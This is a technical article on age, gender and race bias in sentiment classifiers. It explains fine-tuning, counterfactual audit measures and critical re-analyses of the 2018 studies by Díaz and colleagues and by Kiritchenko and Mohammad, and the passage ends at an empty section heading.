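# Age bias and other social bias in fine-tuned sentiment models, and how audits test for it

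## How sentiment models are fine-tuned and how a bias test works

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts text by the attitude it expresses. A sentiment classifier assigns each text a label such as positive, neutral or negative, usually with a probability for each. Many classifiers are language models that developers first trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to the labelling task with a smaller set of examples. Researchers have repeatedly found that the label or probability can shift when the only change to a sentence is the age, gender, race or religion of the person it describes. Age has received much less attention than gender and race, and some of the best-known tests omit it.

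Companies use these models on text that arrives faster than people can read it. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) lists product reviews, financial forecasting, hiring platforms and mental-health diagnostics among the uses, and cites Salesforce, ServiceNow and Atlassian as business-software firms that rely on sentiment signals to measure customer satisfaction. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds politics, education and healthcare. In these settings, a small bias can do harm without anyone noticing. Suppose a shop scores its staff by the average sentiment of customers' comments. If "He was patient with an elderly customer" gets a lower score than the same sentence about a young customer, staff who serve older people will get lower scores, and the averages won't show why.

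### From general text to sentiment labels

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the method that many later classifiers follow. It starts with pre-training, the first, general training of a language model on unlabelled text. BERT's text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training program picks out 15% of the word pieces in each passage, hides most of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the originals well from the words on both sides. Whatever the network learns about "elderly" at this stage comes from the sentences in which people wrote the word.

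Fine-tuning is the further training of such a model on examples of one task, and it begins with a new part. BERT's smaller version turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. The developer adds a classification layer on top, which multiplies those numbers by a set of weights and produces one raw score z for each label. With three labels that makes 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights, beside the 110 million that pre-training has already set. A standard function, the softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

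probability of label k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The new weights start at random values, so the labels the model predicts are useless at first. The models in *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) started this way. For each labelled example, the training program computes a loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. The program then shifts all the weights, old and new, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In prompting, by contrast, a user gets the model to do the task through instructions in its input, and the weights don't change.

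Fine-tuning a sentiment model can be a modest task. *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, Hugging Face's description of its widely used English classifier, reports three passes through the data in batches of 32. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, which are phrases from film reviews labelled positive or negative, so fine-tuning takes some 6,300 updates. The resulting model classifies 91.3% of held-out phrases correctly.

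A developer usually saves several versions of a model during fine-tuning and keeps one. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) saved a version after every pass through the training data and chose by performance on held-out validation data, with a penalty for a wide gap between training and validation scores. This is sensible, but all of these measures reflect overall accuracy. If the model scores "elderly" as slightly negative, the loss rises only where a labelled example contradicts that score, and a training set that rarely mentions older people will contain few such examples.

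Large general models can label sentiment from a prompt, which raises the question of whether fine-tuned classifiers are still needed. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) describes this as still debated, and results point both ways. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) compared the two approaches on Turkish shop reviews with three labels. Their best fine-tuned model got 83.7% right, against 77.3% for the best prompted model that answered every item, though they prompted only open models of modest size. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) found the reverse on a harder task with eight emotions. They used macro-F1, a measure that weights rare and common labels equally. Prompting with a few examples scored 0.642, while the best single fine-tuned model scored 0.387, or about 0.59 after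 they added synthetic training reviews.

Cost explains much of why the smaller models are still used. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that a million requests on SST-2 would cost 5 to 8 dollars with fine-tuned models and 192 to 600 dollars with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at January 2026 prices. The best models of each kind were about equally accurate. Motger and colleagues measured response times up to a thousand times shorter for the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned models also have a practical advantage in bias testing, because some measures of bias need the model's probabilities. A fine-tuned model on the tester's own machine gives its full set of probabilities, while commercial interfaces to large models, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, often return only the label or the provider's own substitute for a probability.

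### Three places where bias can enter

The first possible source of bias is the pre-training text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that a huge general corpus may contain biases that the task's own training data lack. They also raise the opposite possibility, that broad pre-training might reduce bias by weakening the accidental associations a model learns from a small set of labelled reviews.

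The fine-tuning text can also introduce an association. Classifiers typically train on reviews that people wrote, and Asyrofi and colleagues warn that such reviews may reflect the writers' biases. Reviews by unprejudiced writers can have the same effect. If the reviews that mention an "elderly" relative are mostly complaints about hearing aids and stairlifts, the word will appear mostly in reviews labeled negative, and the model will learn to associate it with negative sentiment as readily as it does "broken".

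Labels can also introduce bias. Two annotators labelled the 6,381 reviews in Karakaş and Şimşek's Turkish dataset by sentiment. In one review labelled neutral, the reviewer wrote that a garment was tight and of middling quality, and advised buyers to order a size up. Another reader might well call that negative, and Karakaş and Şimşek accept that annotators can reasonably disagree about such cases. Such disagreement is mostly noise with respect to age. It becomes age bias if annotators tend to favour one label in doubtful cases when the text is about an older person, because the fine-tuned model will then reproduce that tendency as part of the task.

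It is hard to tell from the finished model whether a bias came from pre-training or fine-tuning. Hugging Face reports that when its own classifier is given the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY", the probability of a positive label is 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. The model could have learned this association in pre-training, or in fine-tuning from film reviews that mention Afghanistan mainly in connection with war.

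### Text about older people and text by older people

"Age bias" in a sentiment model can mean two faults: lower scores for text about older people, or a higher error rate on text written or spoken by older people, whatever the subject. A model can have either fault without the other. For example, if an older customer writes "Not half bad, I must say" in a review, a penalty on the word "elderly" won't affect the score, but a model trained on young people's tweets may still misread the phrase.

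A sentiment model may score a sentence differently depending on the age of the person it mentions, or it may make more errors on texts by writers of one age group. To look for the first fault, a tester can write two versions of a sentence, one with a young person and one with an old person, and compare the scores. The tester doesn't need to know the correct label, because the test is whether the two scores agree. To look for the second, the tester needs real texts, each with a trustworthy label and the writer's age, and compares error rates between age groups. Such data are scarce. In *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, Aguirre and Dredze (2023) used Trustpilot reviews by writers under 35 or over 45, and they describe the lack of demographic information in training data as a common barrier to building fair systems.

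A test for age bias needs a comparison group. López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, ran a Spanish sentiment model on transcripts of 78 people aged 65 and over talking to a simulated virtual coach. The model often labelled as neutral what human annotators had marked as positive or negative. It failed on older people's speech, but age may not be the reason. The model was trained on social media text and tested on transcribed conversation, and the study included no younger speakers. The model might have done no better on 25-year-olds talking to the same coach about food and leisure.

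Most audits of age bias in sentiment models examine text about older people, because anyone with a word list and a model can run this kind of audit.

### The steps of an audit

A fairness audit is a planned test of whether a system treats social groups differently, with the groups, data, measures and thresholds stated. Auditors first decide which harm to look for and which groups to compare. A hiring platform might worry about applicants in their fifties and a care provider about people in their eighties, and the word "old" fits neither group well. Kardkovács and colleagues used the age terms "teenagers", "middle-aged" and "elderly". The number of groups also affects the result. Three versions of a sentence give three pairs to compare and five versions give ten, so if one mismatch is enough to fail the sentence, dividing ages more finely will produce more failures from the same model.

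People also disagree about which differences in treatment are unfair. In a study reported in *Whose Preferences?* (2024), annotators judged whether two sentences that mention different groups deserve similar treatment. They were most likely to say yes when the sentences differed in gender, and less likely when they differed in race. The study did not include sentence pairs that differed in age, so an auditor cannot assume that the public holds age to the same standard as gender or race.

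Next, the auditor needs test text, which usually consists of counterfactual pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the identity term, the word that marks a person's social group. Some auditors fill blanks in a template such as "The conversation with ___ was irritating". Asyrofi and colleagues took real reviews and replaced every reference to a person consistently, so that "Jake" became "Julia" and each "his" became "her". They tested gender, occupation and country of origin, but not age. Other auditors have a language model write the sentences.

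Whatever the method, the swap has to change only the attribute being tested. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example that a gender test may replace "boy" with "girl" but not with "woman", which would also change age. Isolating the attribute is harder for age than for gender. Changing "the elderly man has retired" to "the teenager has retired" makes the sentence odd, so a shift in score may be a response to the oddity.

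The principle behind the pairs is counterfactual fairness: a decision should be the same in a world where the person belonged to another group. Asyrofi and colleagues write it as a rule. Let f(x) be the label for text x, p(x) the protected features of the text, such as the person's age, and n(x) everything else. Then for any two texts a and b:

if n(a) = n(b) and p(a) ≠ p(b), then f(a) = f(b)

It seems right that a model should give "I met the old woman yesterday" and "I met the young woman yesterday" the same score. But many readers would hear a criticism in "She looked old" that is absent from "She looked young", because the age word itself expresses the attitude. A model that scored those two sentences identically would arguably be making a mistake, so an auditor of age bias has to exclude such sentences or justify including them.

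Running the model is simple, but the auditor needs to record exactly which version was tested. A fine-tuned model whose weights are saved in a file can be tested again next year, whereas the model behind a commercial interface may change whenever its provider updates it. After the run, the auditor computes a measure, compares it with a threshold fixed in advance, and reports the outcome along with what the test text covered. Reporting the coverage matters most when the test finds no bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues stress that tests like theirs can detect the biases they are designed to find but cannot rule out others, and they warn that a system may pass and still cause harm.

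### Three measures, and five pairs that give three answers

Suppose an audit has n counterfactual pairs. For pair i, let yᵢ be the model's probability of "positive" for the version with the young person, and oᵢ its probability for the version with the old person.

The **mean score gap** is the average signed difference:

mean score gap = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − oᵢ)

A value above zero means that the older versions score lower on average. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use this formula for gender and for race or migrant status, with whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so their gaps can run from −4 to 4. Gaps between probabilities run from −1 to 1, so readers have to rescale before comparing studies that use different scores. Gaps with opposite signs can also cancel out, as when one pair at +0.3 and another at −0.3 average to zero. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore also report the variance and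 examine which labels changed into which.

The **flip rate** is the share of pairs whose two sentences get different labels:

flip rate = (number of pairs with label(yᵢ) ≠ label(oᵢ)) / n

A model with two labels usually outputs "positive" when the probability of that label is at least 0.5, while one with three labels outputs whichever has the highest probability.

The **threshold count** is the number of pairs whose scores differ by more than a chosen amount t, in either direction. As a share of all pairs:

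threshold count = (number of pairs with |yᵢ − oᵢ| > t) / n

Kardkovács and colleagues treat a difference above 0.2 as significant and cite earlier work that proposed 0.05; published audits have no agreed value.

Here is an invented audit with five pairs.

| Pair | Young version | Old version | Gap | Label flips at 0.5? | Gap over 0.05? | Gap over 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 | no | yes | no |
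| 2 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | no | no | no |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | no | yes | no |

The gaps add up to 0.29, so the mean score gap is 0.29 / 5 = 0.058 against the older versions. One pair in five changes its label, so the flip rate is 20%. No pair differs by more than 0.2, so the threshold count is 0% at a threshold of 0.2, but it is 60% at a threshold of 0.05. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that 0%, 20% or 60% of the pairs show bias, using the same model and sentences.

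Pair 2 accounts for more than half of the total gap. Without it, the mean gap falls to 0.03 and the flip rate to zero. Its label flips because its scores lie on either side of the 0.5 cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4, both scores would get the same label. Pairs 1 and 5 each have a gap of 0.06, at opposite ends of the scale, but their scores are too far from the cut-off for the gap to change the label. Auditors can also combine the criteria. Kardkovács and colleagues fail a pair if its labels differ or if its scores differ by more than the threshold. Under that rule, the 0.2 threshold gives a failure rate of 20% here instead of 0%, because pair 2's labels differ.

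Which figure matters more depends on how the shop uses the output. If it averages the scores of its customers' comments, the 0.058 matters more, because every small gap affects the average. The 20% matters more if the shop sends each comment labelled negative to a manager, since it is then acting on labels.

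## Fifteen sentiment tools tested on "old" and "young" (2018)

Work on age bias in sentiment analysis usually goes back to *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which compared the labels 15 sentiment tools gave to the same sentences about "old" and "young" people. The review *AI ageism* (2022) counts it among the "single studies" that had found age bias in algorithms. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as the work on age and sentiment.

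Díaz and colleagues presented their results in April 2018, months before BERT appeared. None of their 15 tools is a pre-trained language model fine-tuned for sentiment, so the numbers are not a reliable guide to current classifiers.

Nine of the tools combine a word list with rules. Each word on the list has a fixed score; SO-CAL, for instance, uses scores from −5 to +5 that were assigned by hand. The tool looks up the words of a sentence, combines their scores and adjusts for things like negation. Two tools, Sasa and Sentiment140, are classifiers trained on tweets. The remaining four combine word lists with machine learning.

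With a plain word list, swapping "old" for "young" can change the label only if the list contains at least one of the two words. PANAS-t, a list of 50 mood words, probably contains neither. The 15 tools are also not fully independent of each other. Díaz and colleagues took them from *SentiBench*, a 2015 benchmark by Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, which ran several plain word lists, including AFINN, EmoLex and PANAS-t, through the sentence rules of another tool, VADER. Díaz and colleagues probably used those versions, in which case those tools differ only in their word lists.

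### One word swapped in 121 sentences

Díaz and colleagues took their test sentences from a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination, among other topics. They collected 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments from 2004 to 2016 and sampled 162 sentences containing "old". They dropped sentences in which the word described a thing ("old movie") or stated an age ("the 32-year-old"), those that already mentioned youth, and those with complicated grammar, which left 121. In each remaining sentence, they replaced "old", "older" or "oldest" with "young", "younger" or "youngest". They then ran both versions through all 15 tools, producing 3,630 labels, each negative, neutral or positive.

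Using real sentences is an advantage over using invented ones, but the test only replaces "old" with "young", which can produce unnatural sentences. For example, "Old age is worth waiting for" becomes "Young age is worth waiting for". This could matter a good deal for a model that processes the whole sentence, though it hardly matters for a word list, which scores words one at a time. Díaz and colleagues repeated the analysis with 558 sentences of their own and reported similar results.

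The main finding was that sentences with "young" were 66% more likely to get a positive label than the same sentences with "old". This comes from a regression on the labels from all the tools together, which gave a ratio of 1.66 (95% interval 1.30 to 2.11). For negative labels the ratio was 0.88 (0.68 to 1.15). That interval includes 1, so this part of the study gives no clear evidence that "old" attracted more negative labels. Later summaries have blurred the difference between the positive and negative results. For example, *Multimodal text-audio sentiment in clinical aphasia speech using NLP* describes the tools as interpreting language about older adults "more negatively".

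Díaz and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each tool. Only 4 of the 15 were significantly more likely to label the "young" sentences positive. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such result in 15 tests, so four is probably not luck. Some of the effects were large, with ratios of 2.56 for SO-CAL, 3.18 for EmoLex and 4.12 for SentiWordNet. The SentiWordNet ratio compares positive labels with negative ones, because that tool labelled none of the sentences neutral. Two tools were less likely to label a "young" sentence negative, and one was more likely.

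So a few tools heavily favoured "young", and most showed no detectable preference. The team's short version of the paper (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) repeats the 66% figure but omits the results for individual tools.

### Which tools the 66% applies to

The ratio of 1.66 applies to the five word-list tools whose makers validated them on something other than social media. It is not an average over all 15 tools, because the regression contains interaction terms, which let the effect of "young" differ between kinds of tool. In such a regression, the coefficient for "young" on its own is the effect in the reference group, which here is those five tools.

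For trained tools, the 1.66 has to be multiplied by a further published factor of 0.59 (interval 0.42 to 0.85):

1.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.98

A ratio of 0.98 amounts to no visible effect. For tools validated on social media, the extra factor is 0.84, with an interval of 0.60 to 1.18.

Reading the ratio as "66% more likely" to be positive also overstates the effect, because the ratio compares positive labels with neutral ones, not all labels. In the reference group, the published coefficients imply 0.76 positive and 0.70 negative labels for every neutral label for sentences with "old". The positive share is therefore 0.76 / (1 + 0.76 + 0.70), or 31%. With "young", the two numbers become 0.76 × 1.66 = 1.26 and 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.62, and the positive share is 1.26 / (1 + 1.26 + 0.62), or 44%. The positive share is thus 13 percentage points higher with "young", a relative increase of about 42%.

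The figures below apply the same calculation to the published coefficients for all four groups of tools. Díaz and colleagues printed only the 1.66.

| Tools | Ratio for "young", positive against neutral | Positive share, "old" | Positive share, "young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists, not validated on social media (EmoLex, HappinessIndex, Opinion Lexicon, SO-CAL, VADER) | 1.66 | 31% | 44% |
| Word lists, validated on social media (AFINN, NRC Hashtag, PANAS-t, Umigon) | 1.39 | 18% | 24% |
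| Trained or hybrid, not validated on social media (OpinionFinder, SentiWordNet, Stanford) | 0.98 | 40% | 39% |
| Trained or hybrid, validated on social media (Sasa, Sentiment140, SentiStrength) | 0.82 | 24% | 20% |

If every tool counts equally, the share of positive labels is about 28% for "old" and about 33% for "young". This difference of about five percentage points still favours "young", but it is much smaller than the headline implies.

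The group figures are rough. Díaz and colleagues describe four tools as hybrids, but their regression has only two types, and a remark about SentiWordNet suggests they counted hybrids as trained. SentiWordNet strongly favoured "young", so the 0.98 for its group must combine tools that lean in different directions. The 0.82 in the last row depends on an assumption built into the regression, that the two extra factors multiply. Individually, Sentiment140 leaned slightly towards "young", and Sasa was significantly less likely to label a "young" sentence negative. VADER's place in the table is also doubtful, because Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as developed for Twitter and other social media, and its makers tested it on tweets as well as reviews and newspaper comments.

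Díaz and colleagues' regression doesn't support one of their listed contributions, the finding that tools validated on social media show more age bias. The factor of 0.84 points towards a smaller gap for those tools, and its interval includes 1. The regression does show that these tools gave fewer positive labels overall, whichever age word a sentence contained.

### Adjectives that lean old or young

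People often write about age without using an age word, so Díaz and colleagues used word vectors to find ordinary adjectives associated more with one age group than another. A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, here between 25 and 300 of them. A program learns the numbers from the words that tend to occur nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Many relations between words appear as roughly constant differences between vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

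To make a "younger" version of "stubborn", the program computes

v = v(stubborn) − v(old) + v(young)

and picks the word whose vector points most nearly in the direction of v. Closeness of direction is measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. With invented vectors of two numbers each, let "old" be (−0.6, 0.1), "young" (0.8, 0.1) and "stubborn" (−0.2, 0.9). Then v is (1.2, 0.9). If "courageous" is at (0.7, 0.6), its cosine with v is above 0.99, while "obstinate" at (−0.3, 0.8) reaches only 0.28, so the program returns "courageous".

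One of the real sets of vectors gave that answer. Adding "old" and subtracting "young" instead gave "obstinate". For "unique", the younger version was "innovative" and the older one was "distinctive". As a control, Díaz and colleagues used the word closest to the original adjective with no age shift. For "stubborn", this was also "obstinate".

They did this for the 500 most common English adjectives with ten published sets of vectors, all made by a method called GloVe from Wikipedia and news text, web pages or tweets. The resulting words went into three templates, such as "The ___ person wrote an amazing novel", with "man" and "woman" as alternatives to "person". This made 135,000 sentences and just over two million labels. The ratios compare each version with the control word:

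| Adjective | Positive label (95% interval) | Negative label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| "Younger" version | 1.09 (1.075 to 1.101) | 0.94 (0.926 to 0.952) |
| "Older" version | 0.91 (0.899 to 0.921) | 1.03 (1.017 to 1.045) |

The ratio between the younger and the older adjectives is about 1.2 (1.09 divided by 0.91). More tools showed the pattern here than in the test with "old" and "young" themselves, with 12 of the 15 significantly less likely to give the older adjectives a positive label than the control words. Vectors made from tweets produced the largest differences and those from Wikipedia the smallest. The very narrow intervals are less trustworthy than they look, because the two million labels all come from the same 500 adjectives, and each chosen word recurs in nine sentences and 15 tools.

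This test uses the 15 tools to measure bias in word vectors, which place words of praise closer to "young". A tool that scores "courageous" above "obstinate" is working correctly. Most of the 15 don't use word vectors, so the result bears more directly on classifiers that start from representations learned from large amounts of text.

The vector arithmetic has a known weakness. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard programs never return a word that was in the question. A program completing "man is to doctor as woman is to" therefore cannot return "doctor", and instead returns "gynecologist", which looks like prejudice. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the answer was "doctor". Removing it also reduced accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 74% to 21%, mostly because the nearest word was one already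 in the question.

The same thing may have happened with age. The word closest to "stubborn" shifted slightly toward youth may well be "stubborn". Díaz and colleagues don't discuss this, but their control for "stubborn" was "obstinate", so their program probably excluded the original word. If so, every adjective had to become a different one, however slight the shift in age. The control words reduce the problem because they also had to differ from the original. Díaz and colleagues also counted all 500 adjectives rather than hand-picking striking examples, which Nissim and colleagues criticise in other work. The direction of the result is probably sound, but its size is hard to interpret.

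Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, found bias in the same direction without using analogies. Rozado subtracted a group of vectors for words at one end of the age scale from a group for words at the other end, which gave an axis along which any other word could be placed. He then placed 3,623 words on it that human raters had marked as positive or negative. In seven widely used sets of vectors, including GloVe sets built from the same kinds of text that Díaz and colleagues used, positive words lay towards youth and negative words towards old age. Sixteen other word lists gave the same association. The objection about banned answers doesn't apply here because the method doesn't involve finding a substitute word.

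*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) had earlier found that the vectors of eight young people's names were closer to pleasant words than those of eight old people's names, with a large effect size of 1.21.

Rozado is unsure whether all this should count as bias. Old age is associated with illness and death, which people describe in negative words, so vectors that link them may simply reflect how people use language. That is a fair description of the vectors, but it doesn't justify a sentiment tool scoring a comment lower because the customer in it was old.

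### Retraining without the age words

In the last part of the study, Díaz and colleagues tried to remove the bias by changing the training data. They used the data behind Sentiment140, more than a million tweets that a program had labeled based on their emoticons. They trained the same simple classifier three times: on all the tweets, on only the 13,781 that contained "old" or "young", and on all the others. They tested each version on 169 counterfactual pairs from the older bloggers' site. The classifier had two labels, positive and negative, and they measured the mean score gap in the probability of "positive".

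| Training tweets | Mean for "young" | Mean for "old" | Mean score gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 | 0.023 to 0.111 |
| Only those with age words | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 | 0.023 to 0.111 |
| All except those with age words | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 | −0.038 to 0.050 |

Removing at most 1.4% of the tweets cut the gap to about a tenth of its size. Díaz and colleagues also report how many more sentences became positive after the swap, but they inconsistently give 13.61% and 13.26% for the classifier trained on all tweets, so the gaps are safer to rely on.

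Sentiment140 had shown no significant bias in the earlier test with three labels. The new classifier was a different program trained on the same data. The new test also had more sentences and used probabilities, which can show gaps too small to change a label.

The success of the retraining is much less informative than it looks, because of the kind of classifier involved. It was a bag-of-words model, which reduces a text to counts of its words and ignores their order. Training gives each word j a weight wⱼ, and the probability p of a positive label follows from

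log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ wⱼ × (number of times word j occurs)

where b is a constant. The two sentences of a pair differ in a single word, so the right-hand side changes by the weight of "young" minus the weight of "old" and by nothing else. For a sentence with p near 0.5, a difference of 0.27 between those weights is enough to produce a gap of 0.067.

Deleting every training tweet that contains "old" or "young" leaves the model with no weight for either word. According to *Feature extraction*, in the documentation of scikit-learn, the software library that Díaz and colleagues used, words that did not occur in the training text are "completely ignored" afterwards. "The old man smiled" and "The young man smiled" both reduce to "the", "man" and "smiled". Sentences that differ only in these two words therefore get exactly the same score, whatever the remaining tweets contain and however prejudiced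 their writers were.

After the filtering, only two of the 169 pairs still got different labels. The small gap that remained probably comes from other forms of the words, such as "older" and "younger", which appear in some of the test sentences. A bag-of-words model treats "older" as a separate word from "old", so these forms kept their weights if the filter removed only tweets with the exact words "old" and "young".

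Díaz and colleagues designed the experiment to distinguish whether the bias came from the labels of tweets that mention age, from a shortage of such tweets, or from the rest of the data. They concluded that it came from the labels. But a shortage of such tweets could not have produced a gap between "old" and "young", because a bag-of-words model with no examples of either word treats them identically. The rest of the data could not have produced a gap either.

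The gap in the unfiltered classifier is a real finding, though, because it came from the tweets. Nothing in the arithmetic forces the weight of "old" below that of "young". Díaz and colleagues suggest the gap arose partly because Twitter's users were mostly young. They doubt that text by older people would fix this, since older people also absorb negative ideas about age. Many of the 13,781 tweets will have been about old phones and old friends, but a smaller set of 1,550 examples, limited to phrases about people such as "young man", gave similar outputs.

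The intervals in the table seem too wide for the paired test that Díaz and colleagues describe, which looks at the difference within each pair. In a bag-of-words model those differences should be similar, and for the filtered classifier nearly all should be zero, so the intervals should be narrow. A comparison of two unrelated sets of sentences would give intervals as wide as the published ones. If Díaz and colleagues ran that comparison instead, the evidence for bias in the unfiltered classifier is stronger than the paper reports.

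The remedy leaves the classifier with no weight for "old", so it gives "I feel old" the same score as "I feel". Díaz and colleagues do not report how much this reduces accuracy on text about ageing. They also note that the filter does not affect coded language. The model keeps whatever weight it has learned for "frail" or "courageous".

That guarantee doesn't hold for a pre-trained model such as BERT, which already has a representation of "old" when fine-tuning begins. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) tests such models for age associations with 650 prompts based on 65 stereotypes, such as the claim that young people lack a work ethic. Deleting every review that contains "old" from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. Fine-tuning also changes weights that all words share. If the representation of "old" resembles those of words that are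 common in negative reviews, the model can learn to score "old" low without seeing it in any labelled example.

Díaz and colleagues warned that their method might fail with recurrent neural networks, which take word order into account. For a pre-trained model, the outcome depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Only an experiment that removes identity terms from its fine-tuning data can show whether the method works.

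## Template tests of 219 English systems and of models in other languages

In May 2018, a month after Díaz and colleagues presented their study of "old" and "young", Kiritchenko and Mohammad published a much larger test in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. It covered gender and race but not age. Many later tests reuse or extend its sentences, called the Equity Evaluation Corpus. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025), for example, applies them to prompted large language models to test for gender and race bias.

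### Eleven templates and 8,640 sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote 11 short templates. Seven have a blank for a person and a blank for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was ___". The other four have only a blank for a person and express no emotion, as in "I saw ___ in the market".

Sixty words or phrases can fill the person blank. Forty are first names from the lists that Caliskan and colleagues had used with word vectors, ten for each combination of gender and race (African American or European American). The other twenty are noun phrases in pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother". Each emotion template takes 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The total is therefore

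7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences

The systems came from SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition to rate tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. Some entries rated the intensity of one of the four emotions, and others rated valence, or how positive the writer's state of mind was. The teams ran their systems on the 8,640 sentences without knowing that the sentences tested for bias, so they could not tune their systems for the test.

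The 219 systems are submissions from 50 teams, and a team that entered all five tasks counts five times. Only 36 submissions were for predicting valence, the task closest to ordinary sentiment analysis. Like the tools that Díaz and colleagues tested, the systems predate BERT. Many teams combined scores from word lists with neural representations of the tweets.

### How many submissions favoured one group

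If the person is left blank, the templates and emotion words give 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 different sentences. For each sentence, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made 11 gender comparisons, one for each of the ten noun pairs and one between the average scores for the female and male names. That makes 1,584 pairs of scores per submission. For race, they compared the average scores for the African American and European American names once per sentence, which gives 144 pairs.

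They then ran a paired t-test, which checks whether the mean gap is too far from zero to be a likely result of chance:

t = mean gap / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of pairs. Testing 219 submissions for two kinds of bias takes 438 tests, and at the usual 5% level about 22 would be significant by chance even if no system were biased. The study therefore used the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by 438, and counted a result only if its p-value was below about 0.0001.

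| Task | Submissions | Gender: no significant difference | Female higher | Male higher | Race: no significant difference | African American higher | European American higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

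Across all tasks, 167 of the 219 submissions (76%) gave scores that differed significantly by gender, and 186 (85%) gave scores that differed significantly by race. The racial differences are more worrying because they ran in the same direction in every task. Most submissions rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful, sadder, less joyful and less positive. The direction of the gender differences was mixed, and on valence more submissions favoured women than favoured men.

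The gaps were mostly small, averaging 0.03 or less in the submissions with a significant difference. Of the 36 valence submissions, 29 rated African American names lower, by an average of 0.011. A gap of that size would rarely change a label, though it would affect an average over thousands of comments. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give 0.34 as the largest gap for a single pair, but that figure must leave out one very poor system whose gaps ran from −1 to 1.

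Many submissions could fail with such small gaps because the test is very sensitive when n is large. With 1,584 pairs, a mean gap of a tenth of s is enough to fail, even after the correction. If s is 0.03, that is a gap of 0.003. The test also treats the pairs as independent, although they share 11 templates and a few dozen words. A significant result therefore shows that a submission tended to score one group higher on these sentences, but it is weaker evidence about other text.

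A submission could also pass for bad reasons. On the anger task, the 12 submissions with no significant gender difference had larger gaps than the others, but their gaps averaged about 0.04 in each direction and so cancelled out. The very poor system with gaps from −1 to 1 may account for much of this. Most submissions that passed were also poor at rating tweets, and a program that gave every sentence 0.5 would have passed with no gap at all.

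Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the cause because they lacked details of the resources each team had used. However, a simple baseline trained only on the words in the competition's tweets scored African American names very slightly higher on valence, while most submissions scored them lower. The tweets alone therefore probably don't explain the racial pattern, and the word vectors and word lists that teams added are more likely sources.

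### Why translated templates are hard

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues extended the corpus to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They tested for gender bias in all four languages, and for bias by race or migrant status in all but Chinese.

English templates are easy to fill because the rest of the sentence hardly changes with the person. In German, the words for the person change form with gender and role in the sentence. Spanish adjectives agree with the person's gender, so "he is angry" and "she is angry" differ in the adjective as well as the pronoun. Spanish also expresses some emotions with "to be" and others with "to have". Japanese needed separate active and passive forms. Chinese has no such agreement, but a literal translation of "found himself in a ___ situation" sounds unnatural, so the team reworded it. Native speakers helped with all the translations. The team checked 200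 generated sentences per language, made corrections and repeated the check.

The team also had to choose what to compare a minority group with. Writers seldom mention that someone belongs to the majority, so the German test usually compares "the Turk" with a plain "him". This keeps both sentences natural, but the swap adds a mention of nationality as well as changing the group. An auditor testing for age bias can likewise compare "an elderly man" with "a young man" or with "a man", and the two comparisons may give different results.

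### Pre-trained models against a word-count model

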